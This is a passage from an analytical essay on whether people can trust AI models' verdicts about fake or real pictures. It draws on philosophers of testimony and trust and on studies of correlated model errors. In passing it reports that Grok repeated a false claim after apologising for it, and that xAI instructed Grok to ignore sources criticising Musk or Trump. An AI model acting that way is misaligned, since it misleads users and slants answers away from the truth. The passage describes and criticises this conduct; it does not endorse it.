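Goldman thinks track record may be the best test of whether to trust someone's word. Few people today could predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether a prediction was right. Somebody who keeps making correct predictions must know something, even if nobody else understands the method. Users can test an assistant in the same way, by saving its verdict on a picture and checking that verdict against the original photograph when it turns up.

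One person can rarely collect enough cases to measure an assistant's accuracy. If an assistant is right about 16 of 20 pictures, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and the company may have replaced the model before the user reaches 20. Organisations can collect many more cases, so tests like Full Fact's daily questions are useful, as long as they record the answers before anyone publishes a fact-check.

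Goldman also points out that many questions experts answer have thousands of possible answers, so a correct one is unlikely to be luck. The question of whether a picture is real or fake has only two, and a coin flip would be right half the time. An assistant would almost never guess the correct photographer, place and date. If it names them and links to a page where the user can confirm them, that one answer is better evidence of competence than several correct verdicts of "real" or "fake".

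Not everyone accepts that these tests work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, doubts that laypeople who try to work out which expert is more reliable will end up with better justified beliefs. For assistants, this is a strong objection to judging them by their arguments, but a weaker one to relying on a published track record, because reading a count of past errors takes no expertise.

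### When a recording needs a witness

Photographs and clips used to settle disputes between witnesses. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) calls recordings a backstop for testimony, meaning what people tell one another. Recordings sometimes correct particular falsehoods, as when an Oval Office tape showed that Richard Nixon had lied about the Watergate cover-up. More often, no one plays a recording, but knowing that one may exist gives people a reason to be honest and careful. Rini thinks this deterrent effect matters more, at least for public events, and fears that deepfakes will weaken it.

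The philosopher Don Fallis argues that a video is evidence of an event to the extent that such a video is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it did not. Convincing fakes make the video more likely to exist even if the event did not happen, so it is weaker evidence. Fallis told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that if deepfakes become cheap and easy to make, videos would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

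Suppose there is a 50% chance that a politician took a bribe. If it happened, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will appear. If it did not, there is a 0.5% chance that somebody will produce a convincing fake. The video is 100 times as likely to appear if the politician is guilty, so seeing it raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 99%. If cheap tools raise the chance of a fake to 5%, the same video raises the probability only to 91%.

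An assistant can restore some of the video's lost value as evidence. If it correctly judges 80% of real videos and 80% of fakes, a verdict of "real" raises the probability of guilt from 91% to about 98%. To get back to 99%, it would have to judge about 91% of each correctly. This assumes that the forger did not test the fake on the same assistant before publishing it.

However, relying on even an accurate assistant makes a recording less useful as a check on rumours. Rini values recordings because they are partly independent of what anybody says. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* explains the fear that realistic fakes will force viewers back to relying on the word of whoever made the video. A viewer who asks an assistant relies on one more party, whose answer may also rest on testimony. Grok's verdict on the Netanyahu café video seems to have rested partly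 on an anonymous account's caption.

Another philosopher, Joshua Habgood-Coote, replies that recordings were never trustworthy by themselves. People have faked photographs since the early days of photography. Viewers could still believe most pictures because photographers, editors and archives followed rules about making and publishing them, and those who broke the rules could lose their reputations. On this view, deepfakes are a problem for those social practices, and better detection software is only a small part of the solution. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also disputes the predictions of Rini and Fallis, arguing that deepfakes can do major political harm only under particular conditions, at least in countries with sophisticated mass media.

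One of Rini's own examples fits this reply, because it shows that even a genuine film needs somebody to establish what it covers. Abraham Zapruder's film of the assassination of John F. Kennedy helped investigators sort out conflicting witness accounts. But Rini notes a theory that Zapruder started filming after the first of the three shots, and that the film misled investigators because they assumed it covered all three. The recent cases fit too, since Getty's archive exposed the altered dinner photograph, and Reuters and a café's own pictures settled the question about Netanyahu.

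These practices protect a prime minister much better than someone like Saeed Ismail. They are also slow, which is why people ask a chatbot. Habgood-Coote is probably right that social practices made recordings credible, but that doesn't mean they can keep up with the number of pictures people now doubt.

Adam Rose, writing for Poynter (2026), proposes recording where genuine pictures come from instead of trying to label every fake. One method is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If photographers register the hash on the day they take the picture, anyone who later receives the file can calculate the hash again. A match shows that nobody has changed the file, so the user doesn't need an assistant's opinion. But even slightly brightening the picture breaks the match, most people never register their photographs, and a hash can't show that the caption is true.

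### Trusting and relying

If an assistant is going to vouch for pictures, it matters whether people can trust it or can only rely on it. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this distinction in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. Trust, on her account, means depending on another person's goodwill, so it can be betrayed. Her example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could use him as a clock because he took his walks so regularly. Because they were relying only on his habits, they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them.

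An assistant has no evident goodwill towards its users, so on Baier's view they can only rely on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. But they can trust or distrust the company that runs it. When xAI told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, users could reasonably blame people at xAI, and not just treat the fault as they would a clock's error.

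C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, thinks that people can trust objects as well. In his account, trusting something means no longer questioning it. A climber trusts a rope by putting full weight on it and thinking about the next hold. People have to trust most things this way most of the time, since nobody can question everything. The danger is that someone who has stopped questioning a source will not notice when its answers get worse.

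Nguyen's account of trust describes the users better, and Baier's is more informative about what the companies owe them. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment rated the detectors low on trust but still followed much of their advice. They might have denied trusting a machine in Baier's sense while doing something close to what Nguyen describes.

The dispute matters in practice because it affects who has to answer for a false verdict. According to Rini, testimony works partly because people don't want to become known as liars or idiots for repeatedly passing on falsehoods. This doesn't restrain Grok, which apologised for its mistake about the girl in Gaza and then repeated it. If a newspaper had made the error that led people to accuse Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation, he could have demanded a correction from its editor.

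Companies have reasons to describe their assistants as mere tools. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that xAI called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" in a lawsuit against a user over sexual images. The company was talking about pictures that users make with Grok, and it may take a different view of Grok's verdicts on whether pictures are real. The description would fit those verdicts badly, because the user chooses the picture and the question but doesn't control whether Grok answers "real" or "fake", and so isn't to blame if the answer is wrong.

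A company could accept responsibility by promising a specific level of accuracy on a given kind of picture, publishing its errors and correcting people it had misinformed. Google comes closest with SynthID, because it makes a specific claim about what its watermark means. Companies promise nothing about most other verdicts. It may still be sensible to rely on an answer that no company takes responsibility for, but the user has good reason to keep asking questions.

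### Asking a second assistant

Comparing answers from several assistants can help. Asking Grok again about the state dinner photograph did not, since it repeated its answer, but ChatGPT and Gemini both called the picture fake and Copilot gave no verdict. Anyone who asked all four would have had a reason to look for the original.

Suppose three assistants are each right on 80% of pictures and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 51.2% of pictures (0.8³), and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%. If the assistants share all their errors, the majority is right on only 80%, the same as each assistant alone.

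Asking three assistants improves accuracy only on the pictures where all three agree. If half the pictures are fake and the assistants are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time, while a two-to-one vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single assistant. The split over the dinner photograph was therefore a good reason to investigate rather than consider the matter settled.

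Goldman explains why agreement can be worthless. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, the opinion of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own. The followers need not even be completely obedient. What matters is the ratio

P(Y says "fake" | X says "fake" and it is fake) / P(Y says "fake" | X says "fake" and it is real)

where X and Y are the two judges. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio is 1, and Y's agreement is no evidence at all. To add something, Y must have some chance of noticing when X is mistaken, either by looking at separate evidence or by thinking critically about X's reasons.

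Language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

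Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 votes. However many such models somebody added, the total could never exceed about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

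The correct answer in that test was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the pattern also appears in *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 vision-language models on questions about images. Their results had a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them, and the 17 models together were worth about three independent voters.

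To see what a correlation of 0.39 would do to the three assistants above, suppose that they all give the same answer on 39% of pictures, as if they were one assistant, and judge the other 61% independently:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 85.9% | 80% |
| All three agree | 52% | 71% | 100% |
| Unanimous verdict is right | 98.5% | 88% | 80% |
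| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 8.3% | 20% |

The majority answer's accuracy falls by less than four points, but all three assistants are now wrong together about ten times as often. A careful user who asked all three would stop checking once they agreed, and so would miss these errors.

Choosing assistants from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, that happens at a rate of

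p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one version of their test, which read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly. The formula shows why improving accuracy usually helps more than lowering the correlation. Two assistants that each miss 20% of fakes, with a correlation of 0.36, will both miss 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and using assistants that each miss 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

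Some groups of models do perform better than their individual members. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a committee of vision-language models looked for statements in other models' answers that the picture did not support. When the committee flagged every passage that at least two members had marked, it beat each member on two of the three measures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups chosen for their diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten of its tests. The reduction was at most 4.3 per 100 questions, and less than one on several tests. Voting also can't produce a right answer that no member gives. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models failed on the same 5% or so of a set of mathematics problems, but at least one model answered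 each of 130 graduate-level science questions correctly.

None of these studies measured shared errors in authenticity judgments, where the figures could be higher or lower. Assistants that lean in opposite directions, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did on portraits, should rarely make the same mistake. But most of the 24 systems that Yu and colleagues tested accepted the same edited photographs. After the San Francisco Chronicle published photographs in June 2025 of soldiers sleeping on floors during their deployment to Los Angeles, people claimed that the pictures came from Afghanistan in 2021. PolitiFact traced the claims to wrong answers from both ChatGPT and Grok.

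A human fact-check isn't always a separate opinion either. In December 2025, a picture of Donald Trump using a walking frame circulated. Duke (2025), in *Image Showing President Trump Using Walker Is NOT Real*, called it fake because Gemini had reported a SynthID watermark. The conclusion may well be right, but a reader who had already asked Gemini would learn little from the article. A news agency's original photo of the same scene would have been new evidence.

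Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no second assistant, which is to put a claim and its opposite to the same model. For example, a user can ask whether a picture is an unaltered photograph and then, in a new chat, whether somebody made or altered it with AI. If the assistant answers "yes" both times, at least one of the answers is wrong. Consistent answers prove much less, because an assistant can be wrong in the same way both times.

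### One verifier for everyone

Suppose a million people see a picture and each has an 80% chance of judging it correctly. If they judge independently, about 200,000 will be wrong about any given picture, and most of the people they talk to will be right. If they all ask one assistant that is right 80% of the time and always gives everyone the same answer, they will all be wrong about one picture in five. The average error rate is the same, but when the assistant is wrong, a person who shows the picture to a friend gets the same wrong answer. Real assistants vary their answers, which weakens the effect, though people can spread one striking answer as a screenshot.

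When several assistants make the same mistake about a picture, the person in it suffers most. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model rated highest. If 20 employers had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Similarly, if someone's genuine photograph looks artificial, one assistant after another could call it a fake.

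The case for a few central verifiers is nevertheless strong. Without them, most people would guess or not check at all, rather than consult a professional. Another fake from the state dinner showed Sam Altman of OpenAI cuddled up to Musk, and Novak reports that Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, shared it as the "photo of the year" before deleting his post. An assistant is available to anyone with a phone and answers in about a minute, while a Community Note takes hours and most posts never get one. An assistant is also more accurate than its users on some tasks. The best model in the portrait study beat every age group, and people in their 60s by the widest margin.

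Hardwig's argument supports relying on central verifiers when they know more than the user. He assumes that even a lesser expert knows more than a layperson, and when that is true, people who insist on judging for themselves to stay independent will be wrong more often. The assumption fails for crisis videos, on which GPT-5.5 did little better than guessing. It also fails when the user can find the original photograph, which is better evidence than the assistant's opinion.

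Some checks have to be run centrally, because only a matching detector can read a SynthID mark, and if everyone had their own copy, forgers could test their fakes on it without limit. A central verifier is also easier to examine and fix than the checking habits of a million people. When Gemini was repeating the first file's watermark result for the next file, Google could fix the fault for everyone at once.

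Google announced that repair after Lead Stories reported the fault. The site's staff could show that Gemini was wrong because they had made the test files themselves and knew the right answers without asking an assistant. If everyone had relied on Gemini to identify marked pictures, nobody could have checked its answers.
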